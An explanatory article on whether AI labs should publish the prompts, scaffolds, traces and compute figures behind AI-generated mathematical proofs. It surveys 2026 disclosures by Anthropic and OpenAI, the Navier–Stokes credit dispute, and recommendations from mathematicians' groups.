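# Should AI labs publish the prompts and scaffolds behind benign scientific breakthroughs?

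## What would a lab be publishing?

A large language model is a program that learns from a huge amount of text and then writes replies to the text it receives. AI labs, the companies that build the most capable models, used to test them on school mathematics competitions. By 2026 the labs were announcing new theorems, often without explaining how they had got a model to find the result. Some of the models were not available outside the lab. Mathematicians objected. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations that draws on more than 600 replies to a survey, asks labs to release significant results responsibly. The survey was about OpenAI's announcement that it had many results, which gave no details of them.

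The opposite worry comes from computer security. A method that makes a model better at mathematics might also make it better at breaking into computers, and publishing the method makes it available to everyone. Both sides are arguing about the recipe, meaning the prompts, scaffold and compute budget that together produced a result.

### The vocabulary

A prompt is the text that someone gives a model to start or steer its work. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a run that began when a staff member who is not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Claude did not settle the hypothesis in that run, but it improved a related result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros of a certain function behave as the hypothesis predicts, and Claude raised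 that figure to 67.2%. The staff member's later messages, mostly variants of "keep going", were also prompts.

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts and other agents, which are other models or copies of the same one that each do part of the task. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines it more loosely as additional software that helps an AI system perform a task. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a scaffold from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that lets a ChatGPT model consult a "council" of other companies' models when it gets stuck.

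Many papers say "harness" instead of "scaffold". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* distinguishes the harness, which calls the model, handles its tool calls and determines when to stop, from the scaffold, which consists of the instructions, tools and format the model works from. Under that narrower definition, a lab could keep a promise to publish its scaffold while withholding the harness. The broad sense of "scaffold", which covers both, is therefore safer for a debate about disclosure.

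Elicitation means getting a trained model to show abilities it already has, without retraining it. One example is telling a model to check its draft before it answers.

A trace is a full or summarised record of a model's intermediate reasoning and actions. A full trace of Claude's run would include 2,400 shell commands (typed instructions to a computer) and hundreds of short programs. It would also include the prompts, so a lab that publishes a full trace reveals much of its recipe.

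A verifier is a procedure that automatically checks whether an attempt succeeded. The strictest one in mathematics is Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Looser verifiers are common. For example, a second model can grade a proof, though its grade may change between readings. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that can only refute a claim. It searches small cases for a counterexample, and if it finds none, the claim is neither proved nor refuted.

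Something is dual-use if it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. A program that finds security holes helps a software company fix them and an intruder exploit them. A theorem about prime numbers is hardly dual-use, but the prompts and scaffold that produced it may be, which is why publishing them is disputed.

### The parts of a recipe

Recipes range from a single prompt to a software project with dozens of agents. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, half-jokingly describes the smallest kind, in which the user pastes in the statement of an open problem, adds some words of encouragement, and waits an hour or two. Small and large recipes contain the same eight parts, even if the user of a small one leaves most of them at their defaults.

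The most obvious part is the problem statement. Anderson, a mathematician at Ohio State University, thinks a link to it should be enough, and suggests adding the source file of any relevant paper. General instructions to be rigorous, avoid guessing and keep going would be much the same for any theorem. Field-specific hints, such as advice to try a proof by induction, draw on knowledge of the subject. The distinction matters a good deal to the security argument, because an intruder has no use for advice about induction but might be able to use an instruction that makes a model persist.

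The lab would also be publishing the scaffold and the verifier. In the run Anthropic described, Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which reviewed one another's work and ran thousands of numerical checks. Other subagents looked for counterexamples and proved the finding again from scratch. Claude and a staff member later formalized the proof in Lean.

The last three parts are the compute budget, the number of attempts and the rule for choosing among them. Labs count the budget in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Claude's run used 31 million tokens of output, and none of its first 650 ideas worked. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A 5% chance per attempt becomes about 81% over 32 attempts. But someone still has to pick out a sound proof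 from the bad ones, so a recipe also needs a selection rule. That rule may be as lax as letting the model choose the attempt it rates highest or as strict as requiring a proof that passes in Lean.

A lab can easily leave these last parts out of an announcement, but without them a reader cannot tell whether a method works nearly every time or worked once in a thousand tries.

### A published recipe, step by step

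The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the world championship for school pupils, who are set six problems over two days and must give a complete proof for each. After the 2025 contest, Huang and Yang published a scaffold for such problems, along with its code, two main prompts and settings, in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025). They ran it on three commercial models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok-4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, without retraining them. In each run a single model played every role, with web search, code and all other tools switched off. The procedure has six steps.

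1. The model receives the problem and a solver prompt, and writes a first draft. The prompt puts rigour above a correct final answer and tells the model to report partial results instead of bluffing. Huang and Yang found the drafts "pretty low" in quality.
2. The model reviews its draft and tries to improve it.
3. Under a different prompt, the same model acts as an examiner. It must go through the proof line by line and must not repair anything. It sorts what it finds into critical errors, which break the chain of logic, and justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete. The result is a bug report.
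4. The model may then go over the bug report and delete complaints that are mistaken. This step is optional.
5. The model revises the proof in the light of the report. If it disagrees with a complaint, it rewrites the passage to prevent the misunderstanding. The revised proof goes back to step 3.
6. The software accepts a proof that passes the examiner five times out of five, and rejects one that keeps showing critical errors or major gaps. After a rejection the whole procedure can start afresh.

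One function of the loop is to get around a limit on thinking length. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per query, and it nearly always used them all on the first draft. Even a trivial fact could take a few thousand. Each further step lets the model use up to 32,768 more.

The five readings guard against the examiner's mistakes. If it overlooks a given flaw one time in five, five independent readings would all overlook it about three times in ten thousand. Readings by one model are unlikely to be independent, though, because the model has the same blind spots each time. Huang and Yang also offer only their impressions of the examiner's reliability, which are that it seldom misses critical errors and sometimes reports gaps that no mathematician would count. Requiring five clean readings can also reject sound proofs. If the examiner wrongly faults a sound proof one time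 in ten, that proof survives all five readings only 59% of the time, and the computation used to produce the rejected proofs is wasted.

For comparison, Huang and Yang used scores from MathArena, a project that tests models on recent contests. On the IMO problems, MathArena had each model write 32 solutions to each problem and choose the most promising one, which human graders then marked. The table also includes the International Mathematics Competition (IMC), a contest for university students.

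| 2025 contest | Model | Without the loop | With the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 problems |
| IMO | Grok-4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 problems |
| IMO | GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 problems |
| IMC | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.7% | 94.5% |

The IMC row is the best evidence here. MathArena independently ran the public code on a contest held after Huang and Yang released it, and the score would have placed third among 434 human contestants. The model alone would have placed 92nd. The IMO rows are weaker evidence. Huang and Yang print the full proofs for readers to judge, but they repeated the procedure to get a correct solution, so some of the gain may come from more computation rather than from the checking. None of the three models solved Problem 6. Gemini found the easy bound but based the rest of its proof on a false premise, which suggests that the loop can refine a model's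 ideas but can't supply ones the model wouldn't reach.

In their first experiments, Huang and Yang told Gemini to use induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. They later removed both hints, changed nothing else, and still obtained proofs, though this took more compute. One part of a recipe can therefore substitute for another, in this case compute for hints. A lab that publishes everything except its hints may only be increasing the compute others need to repeat the result.

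### Newer models need less of this

A year later, a model needed almost no recipe for the same contest. In the system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), which describes its tests of the model, Anthropic reports that it gave the model the six problems of the 2026 IMO without a scaffold or tools, told it to write a rigorous, self-contained proof, and limited its output to 256,000 tokens. The model wrote four solutions to each problem. A panel of three other models judged all 24 correct, and human experts who marked one solution per problem gave full marks, 42 out of 42. The token limit is nearly eight times the thinking budget that Gemini had exhausted in 2025, so the model was probably doing some of the work itself that the loop used to do.

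Hasan and colleagues compared five models on the same contest, running each in its provider's own coding agent and then in AutoFyn, a single fixed scaffold. Claude Fable 5 scored a perfect 42 in both, so AutoFyn could not have raised its score. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 2 points from AutoFyn, Claude Sonnet 5 gained 6.3, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 6.7, and GLM 5.2, the weakest of the five, gained 11.3, rising from 20.7 to 32.0. They do not isolate the cause of these gains, and a provider's coding agent is itself a scaffold, so the figures compare two scaffolds rather than a scaffold with none. Still, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, found a similar pattern in a search for software flaws, where richer prompts and context helped weaker models far more than the strongest one.

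Scaffolds are still useful. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on reading specialised charts, it scored 29.6% without tools and 83.0% with them. The run on the Riemann hypothesis used about 60 subagents. As models improve, they stop needing the scaffolds built for problems of a given difficulty, and people build new ones for harder problems. A lab's latest theorem is likely to come from those harder problems.

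### Recipe, proof, weights and access

A lab can release its prompts and scaffold separately from the proof, the model's weights or access to the model. Public debate tends to conflate them.

The proof is the finished argument. A mathematician can read it, and Lean can check it, without any information about how it was produced. The weights are the numbers that training sets inside a model. Anyone with a copy can run the model privately and retrain it, and the developer cannot take the copy back. GLM-5.1 and Gemma-4-31B, two of the models that Galea Curmi and Wilde tested, have public weights. Access is permission to send prompts to a model that stays on the developer's computers, where the developer can monitor, filter or cut off the traffic. When Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5 on a set of hard software and science tasks, safety filters blocked 5% of the requests and passed them to an older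 model.

Huang and Yang published their recipe and proofs. Outsiders could use the models involved, though the weights were secret, and that was enough for MathArena to rerun the method. In August 2026, Anthropic published the paper, the Lean proof, Claude's own account of how it reached the result and detailed transcripts, but the model was an unreleased research version. Outsiders could check the theorem and read how the work had gone, but they could not repeat it. If they tried the same prompts on a public model and failed, they would not know whether the recipe was incomplete or the model too weak.

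### The question

Suppose a lab has a result that gives nobody the means to do harm, and it has decided to publish the proof. It must still decide whether to release the prompts and scaffold behind the proof, to whom, and when. It could publish everything on the day of the announcement. It could choose staged release, which means publishing in steps by time, audience or component, such as the prompts now and the scaffold in six months. Or it could offer managed access, which means giving the sensitive material only to vetted applicants under conditions. Whether to release the model is a separate decision.

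The danger of publishing a recipe depends on two quantities. Transfer is the degree to which a recipe made for one field or model improves results in another. Marginal uplift is what publication adds to an attacker's ability beyond what the attacker would have had anyway. A recipe that transfers perfectly adds no uplift if attackers already use something as good, and a wholly new recipe adds none if it works only on proofs. The benefits of publication should also be measured against what people already have. Mathematicians, for example, would learn little if a lab disclosed Anderson's recipe, because they have it already.

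## What have labs published and withheld so far?

When a lab announces a theorem that its model found, it normally publishes the proof, and by 2026 it usually added a version in Lean. It publishes much less of the prompts and scaffolds that produced the proof. Anthropic released transcripts of one run in August 2026. OpenAI described its largest effort in some detail without printing the prompts, and a month later it released prompts for about ten of 372 results. Outsiders could not use the model behind any of these results at the time of the announcement.

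### Early cases

In 2024 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof, a system that writes its proofs in Lean, had solved three difficult competition problems. According to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, more than a year passed before the methods appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Peer review often takes many months, so the delay doesn't necessarily mean that Google DeepMind chose to keep the methods secret. The paper also covered more than prompts and scaffolds, because Google DeepMind had trained AlphaProof specifically to prove theorems, and nobody could reproduce that training by copying a prompt into another model.

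Poor records can also be an obstacle to publication. In February 2026, the First Proof challenge posed ten research questions whose answers mathematicians had found but never published. OpenAI said that an unreleased model might have solved five of them. The rules barred human help, but The Stack reported that OpenAI's researchers had prompted the model along the way and had not kept clear records of the transcripts. OpenAI wrote that staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful, and asked the model to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented. It said they also passed drafts back and forth between the model and ChatGPT and, for some problems, chose the best of a few attempts by hand.

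Human judgement was therefore part of that recipe, both in the hints and in the selection. OpenAI could describe the recipe afterwards but could not publish it in full, because part of it was never written down. Its researchers later found a technique that they said would give similar results without human help, though The Stack reported that they had tried it on only one of the proofs.

### Anthropic's releases in July and August 2026

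Anthropic made the fullest disclosures of prompts, beginning with security research. In July 2026 its researchers used a Claude model to find weaknesses in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and in a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither finding had a practical effect on systems in use. Anthropic published prompts from the work, and Willison (2026), in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, considered them the best part of Anthropic's article, including their spelling mistakes. In one prompt, the researchers told Claude that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and so do not try. In others, they stopped it from switching to easier targets and reminded it that the goal was a publishable result.

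The zeta-function result followed in August. Anthropic thought the staff member's encouragement, such as "believe in yourself", seemed to have helped Claude overcome its initial doubt that it could make progress. It is hard to tell whether that is right, because the successful session also went much deeper than the first attempt, with about 60 subagents, and Anthropic did not report a run with the same subagents and no encouragement.

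Anthropic broke down the work of those subagents in a footnote to *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Two developed the key mathematical ideas, and 13 fed ideas to them. Another 30 tried to develop new ideas and failed, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. A reader of the proof alone would not learn that half of the subagents produced nothing that went into it. According to a second footnote, a prompt with similar encouragement helped Claude disprove the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra.

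The scaffold was less secret than the unreleased model. Claude worked in Claude Code, a coding agent Anthropic sells to the public, so an outsider could enter the same request in the same product.

### OpenAI's ten results of August 2026

At the start of August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. An internal version of Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, produced the solutions. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, writes that OpenAI published Lean proofs and a walkthrough, but did not publish the prompts or the traces on which the walkthrough was based.

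Even the cost of the solutions is uncertain. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens needed "to find solutions to these problems" cost roughly $2,000 in total. Willison took the company to mean less than $2,000 for each problem. The two readings differ by up to a factor of ten. Willison also pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on without solving them.

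### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It shows that a flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, meaning that speeds in the fluid grow without bound within a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made the question of whether this can happen one of its seven million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. In the proof, a fluid starts at rest, a smooth outside force acts on it, and it forms a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up. Quanta Magazine reported that checking the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

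The main source for the method is OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The company had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September it set the model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others, using agents that could run code and read a saved copy of the internet. OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another.

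The official Navier–Stokes problem comes in four versions. In A and B, the task is to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and in C and D, it is to prove that the flow can break down. OpenAI gave A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so it was looking for a proof and a disproof of smoothness at the same time.

OpenAI also gave its agents some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out a flow. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and found that an Euler flow can develop a singularity even if no outside force acts on it. OpenAI then judged that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and added the Euler solution to their prompts.

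Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and based follow-up prompts on them. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when one became available. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. That group finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify the proof in Lean.

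That is enough to understand the strategy, and a well-funded rival could imitate it, but it is not enough to repeat the run. OpenAI did not publish the prompts, the instructions it gave to Codex, or the 2.7 million messages the agents sent while solving the problem. It also did not say how many groups it ran or how it decided when to share ideas between them. Some of what it withheld would probably be of little use elsewhere. The most important hint in the later prompts was the Euler solution, a theorem about fluids that would not help a model with an unrelated task. OpenAI did publish the procedure that applies to other problems, which is to split up the agents, let them diverge and then pool their best ideas.

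The agents used about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes, more than 4,000 times as many as Claude used on the zeta function. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the solution cost "millions of dollars". Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) calculates that the 300 billion output tokens used across all the problems tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the Navier–Stokes share would cost about $6.5 million, which is consistent with OpenAI's estimate. The internal model may have cost more or less to run.

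### The dispute over credit

OpenAI began work because its researchers heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They later connected the rumour to two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic.

The two had been working for about a year on a method from the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. On 15 August, Scientific American reported, they used it to prove that the Euler equations blow up, and they checked the proof in Lean. Their theorem allowed an outside force, so it differs from OpenAI's Euler theorem. It was a major achievement and a step toward Navier–Stokes, but it did not solve a Millennium problem, so the rumour had exaggerated their result.

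Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning that the pair were using a specific method on a related one. Scientific American reported that OpenAI denied all allegations. In a statement that Willison quotes, Buckmaster said he asked OpenAI when it had sent its first prompt, and that for some time it did not answer directly. He said the parties eventually agreed that OpenAI had sent the prompt within the previous few days, after information about the pair's work had reached the company. OpenAI's published account agrees with this timing, dating the start of the effort to the day of the rumour.

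The accounts differ on who contacted whom. In Willison's summary of the statement, Buckmaster and Alpöge approached OpenAI after hearing that it knew of a breakthrough. OpenAI wrote that, once its proof had passed the Lean check, it contacted them to offer a joint announcement that would recognise their priority. It also offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish, or to let Buckmaster write the paper about OpenAI's result. It would not accept Alpöge as a co-author, because Alpöge works for a competitor.

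A more serious disagreement concerns data. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex, and Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions or given it access to them. OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when Buckmaster asked again about training. In its post, OpenAI wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it was public. It could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. It also argued that the proofs differ significantly and that the two Euler theorems are different results. The difference between the Euler theorems supports OpenAI's case only weakly, because OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem involves an outside force, as the pair's Euler theorem does.

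Publishing dated prompts would show when the work started and whether anyone had suggested the pair's method to the agents, and publishing full traces would show how the agents came to their approach. Neither could show what the model had learned in training, which was the question Buckmaster said had gone unanswered.

During these discussions OpenAI offered Buckmaster and Alpöge "visibility into all of the prompts we used", a small, informal case of managed access. OpenAI therefore had the prompts in a form it could show to outsiders, one of whom worked for a rival lab.

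The episode also bears on how much protection secrecy offers. OpenAI had no recipe from Buckmaster and Alpöge but, by its own account, had a rumour, a stronger model and a great deal of money. Willison compared this to computer security, where a rumour of a flaw can be enough for someone to set agents looking for it, and wondered whether the same was now true of mathematics.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

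On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers covering 372 problems. The papers came from the internal model that OpenAI had used for Navier–Stokes. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that researchers objected to the model being closed.

OpenAI appears to have published prompts for ten of the 372 results, although its own list of what it released does not mention them. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* lists what the company added to its public repository "to promote scientific transparency and openness": ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the compute spent and statistics on the number of problems attempted. OpenAI introduced the list with the word "include" and did not present it as complete. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser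 and Grietzer, 2026) cites the repository itself and reports that ten of the proofs come with the prompts used, and that the same ten have the summaries. On either account, at least 362 of the results came without prompts.

Leech and colleagues also object to the repository's description of the ten summaries as "reasoning traces". A summary can show which approaches the model tried, but it leaves out most of the detail a reader would need to check how the model moved from one to the next.

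The missing prompt may have been short for most of the results. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. Leech and colleagues convert that very roughly into 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000, which is far too little for a group of 10,000 agents. If OpenAI used one standard prompt and changed only the problem statement, it could disclose nearly the whole recipe in a page.

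OpenAI stated in the repository that one of the most striking results did not come from its standard procedure. The result is a 199-page proof that the zeta function has no zeros in a certain strip, where mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver. Leech and colleagues infer that the proof took far more than three hours of compute. The average is therefore a poor guide to how much compute went into the result that readers would most like to know about.

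The attempt count is the most useful detail that OpenAI added. The model made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9%. OpenAI classifies 63% of the 372 results as full solutions, which is about 6% of all the problems attempted. The three-hour average covers only the problems on which the model made progress. If the failed attempts took as long, each result took about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro compute with failures included.

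A few days after the release, Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate, and OpenAI promised to add more. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

### The November 2026 proofs

The most famous result so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge found with Claude and released on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In the August run, a non-mathematician had left the mathematical choices to the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as having guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". An expert's guidance in number theory would be a large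 part of such a recipe, and few people could supply it even if they had the transcripts.

Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that both proofs come with Lean versions. It is unclear how much of the prompts and scaffolds behind any of the November proofs is public.

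### The record side by side

| Result | Model public at announcement? | Prompts | Scaffold | Traces | Compute | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof on competition problems, Google DeepMind, 2024 | No | Not applicable; it works from formal statements | Methods paper over a year later | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Zeta-function zeros, Anthropic, August 2026 | No | Opening request and examples quoted; transcripts released | Claude Code, a public product; subagents' roles described | Detailed transcripts | 31 million output tokens | Yes |
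| Ten open problems, OpenAI, August 2026 | No | No | Unclear | Walkthrough only | About $2,000, in total or for each problem | Yes |
| Navier–Stokes, OpenAI, September 2026 | No | Described; offered privately to two mathematicians | Described | No | About 130 billion output tokens | Yes |
| 372 problems, OpenAI, October 2026 | No | For ten results | Mostly one agent | Summaries for ten results | Average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro | 42% within days |
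| Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic, November 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| VP ≠ VNP, Anthropic and OpenAI, November 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |

The labs have been most open with formal proofs, which reveal almost nothing about the prompts and scaffolds that produced them. They have also shared compute figures fairly freely, but in different units that are hard to compare. Anthropic counted output tokens. OpenAI gave a dollar amount at a different model's prices in August, tokens in September, and hours of a subscription service in October.

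Entries in the table's model column can change quickly. Astra was unreleased when OpenAI published its ten results, but by 8 September Willison could look up its public price. Prompts that nobody outside OpenAI could have used in August might have let others attempt the same problems a month later. A lab that withholds a recipe because the model is private would therefore need to reconsider when that model, or one as good, goes on sale.

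### Why labs withhold recipes

OpenAI did not explain why it left the prompts out of its Navier–Stokes post or why it released so few in October. Labs have given reasons only for related decisions, and most of the other suggested reasons come from outsiders.

Effort is the reason for withholding that OpenAI has come closest to stating. It described its First Proof work as "a fast sprint" and admitted that the process was not as clean as it would have liked. That explains poor records in February, but it is less convincing for September, when OpenAI had the prompts ready to show to Buckmaster and Alpöge. Effort is a stronger reason for withholding traces. Reading 130 billion tokens nonstop at 250 words a minute would take more than 700 years, so a lab would have to rely on software to remove private or sensitive material from a record of that size, or publish it unread.

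Competition has come up explicitly as a reason for other decisions, but not for withholding the mathematics prompts. According to Buckmaster, it was OpenAI's reason for refusing Alpöge as a co-author. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, lists competitive advantage among the reasons for hiding the model's raw reasoning from users. Competition is a plausible explanation for withholding the mathematics prompts too, but this is a guess. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology who led the drafting of a declaration on AI and mathematics, made a broader claim to Scientific American, blaming commercial interest for AI proofs moving "behind closed doors".

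A more specific commercial worry is that a rival can train its own model to imitate another model's traces, a technique called distillation, and so cheaply acquire some of its ability. This would be a good reason to publish summaries instead of full traces, as OpenAI did in October, though OpenAI did not give this reason. It would be a poor reason to withhold prompts, since a few paragraphs written by staff contain none of the model's reasoning. Anthropic, which faces the same rivals, released detailed transcripts in August.

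OpenAI has mentioned security in writing about the model. It reported monitoring and isolating the Navier–Stokes agents, and in October it wrote that it was working to release the model "responsibly". In the same post, it promised to keep updating its disclosure standards, after drawing on recommendations from an advisory group of mathematicians. It did not suggest that the prompts were dangerous.

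No lab appears to have cited misuse as its reason for withholding a mathematics recipe. Anthropic's conduct in July suggests that misuse was not its concern, since it published prompts that had helped a model attack ciphers, which is much closer to offensive work than proving a theorem about fluids. The two labs did withhold their methods in December 2026, when they announced weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, but those findings were themselves sensitive. The labs' silence about misuse in mathematics is only weak evidence of what they think, because a company that believed its prompts would help attackers might not want to draw attention to them.

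## What does science gain from publication?

Experimental scientists publish their methods along with their results. A chemist who reports a new compound explains how to make it, so other chemists can check the claim and use the procedure for something else. Mathematicians have rarely needed to do this, because a proof contains everything a reader needs to check it, and its author can usually explain how they found it. A lab can now publish a correct proof that nobody on its staff fully understands, so some mathematicians want a methods section too.

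### Woit's proposal

On 9 September 2026, the day after OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof, Peter Woit of Columbia University's mathematics department suggested borrowing the rule from experimental science. In *A Modest Proposal*, Woit (2026) argued that people who use AI agents to get a proof, formalized or not, should also explain in detail how they used them. For Navier–Stokes, he wanted to know which agents and training data OpenAI had used, what prompts it had given the agents, and when.

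Experimenters describe their methods partly so that others can repeat the experiment. Woit thought repeatability mattered less in mathematics, where readers check the proof instead, and gave other reasons for publication. Mathematicians could adopt the methods and improve them. A record of the prompts would help settle who did what first. Journals could also treat a theorem obtained by typing "solve problem X" differently from one that grew out of human insight.

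Woit first wrote that announcements like OpenAI's came with "no information at all" about how the labs got their results. That was too strong, since OpenAI had described its strategy and the number of agents, and Woit later added a quotation from OpenAI's account. But OpenAI had not published the prompts, which were a large part of what Woit wanted.

### What mathematicians' groups have asked for

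The most specific requests come from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* explains that OpenAI approached some of the members about setting up an external advisory board, but they formed an independent group instead. They are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, conceded that the labs can ignore them.

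The group published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* on 29 September. It first asked labs to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models altogether. Since they were doing so anyway, it asked them to publish the following for each result:

- the name of the model
- the prompts
- the model's chain of thought, which may be a summary
- the time taken
- the estimated cost of the computation
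- an account of how AI came to be used on that problem.

A lab that releases many results at once should explain how it chose the problems and how many others of similar difficulty its models failed to solve. The group wants labs to search the literature for earlier versions of the ideas, deposit the papers in repositories that no lab controls, and help pay for the work of understanding them.

AGMAI reports that "a clear plurality" of respondents to its survey supported the recommendations. A plurality can be less than half, and people who choose to respond may care more about the subject than those who don't. Hairer also acknowledged that the nine members are not a representative sample of mathematicians.

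The list applies only to results that nobody yet understands. If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, the group asks for the traditional preprint, journal submission and talks, so a lab could avoid the list by having someone on its staff master the proof. The list also doesn't mention the scaffold, although the group strongly encourages labs to release anything else that sheds light on the process. For a run with 10,000 agents, the prompts alone would leave out much of the method. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI work in formal mathematics, has a fuller checklist that includes tools, how agents communicate, stopping rules, search budgets and excluded runs.

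A week after AGMAI's recommendations, OpenAI published attempt counts for its 372 results but prompts for only about ten of them. The Association for Human Mathematics rejected the release, objecting that OpenAI had disregarded the group's first request, to stop using internal models for such work (AHM, 2026).

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) is broader and less specific. It grew out of a conference in the Netherlands in September 2025, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. The declaration asks mathematicians to include a section on tools and computing resources in their papers, but does not specify that the section should contain prompts. It also asks them to follow the principles of open science, the movement to make research transparent and accessible to everyone. It expects collaborations between mathematicians and companies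 to meet at least the standards that apply to other mathematicians, with no exception for proofs that a human understands.

One value in the declaration is that nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a mathematical argument. A lab would satisfy this by publishing a readable proof, even if it kept its prompts secret. The working group's complaint about press releases that omit the information needed for scientific evaluation is more relevant to whether labs should publish their prompts.

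Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard in October 2026, and their main concern was how the profession should reward people. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends giving less credit for the first proof of a result, particularly where AI tools can produce the argument with relatively little work, and giving credit for new ways of using AI in mathematics. Both recommendations strengthen the case for disclosure, because a hiring committee can't judge how much work a proof took without some account of how its author got it, and nobody can receive credit for a method that remains secret.

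*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They objected to rushed announcements, poor attribution and the treatment of famous problems as benchmarks, but did not ask for the prompts. A lab could publish every prompt it used without addressing most of their complaints.

### Spreading methods

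*Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) warns that prompting could become a "secret art" known only to insiders, like the solution to the cubic equation that mathematicians hid in the sixteenth century. Its example of good practice is a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks, for which the entire two-page prompt is public. The prompt sets independent agents to work on different approaches in parallel and has adversarial agents check one another's work. It also includes expert warnings about the conjecture's pitfalls. These would be of little use for another problem, but a mathematician in any field could copy the arrangement of agents.

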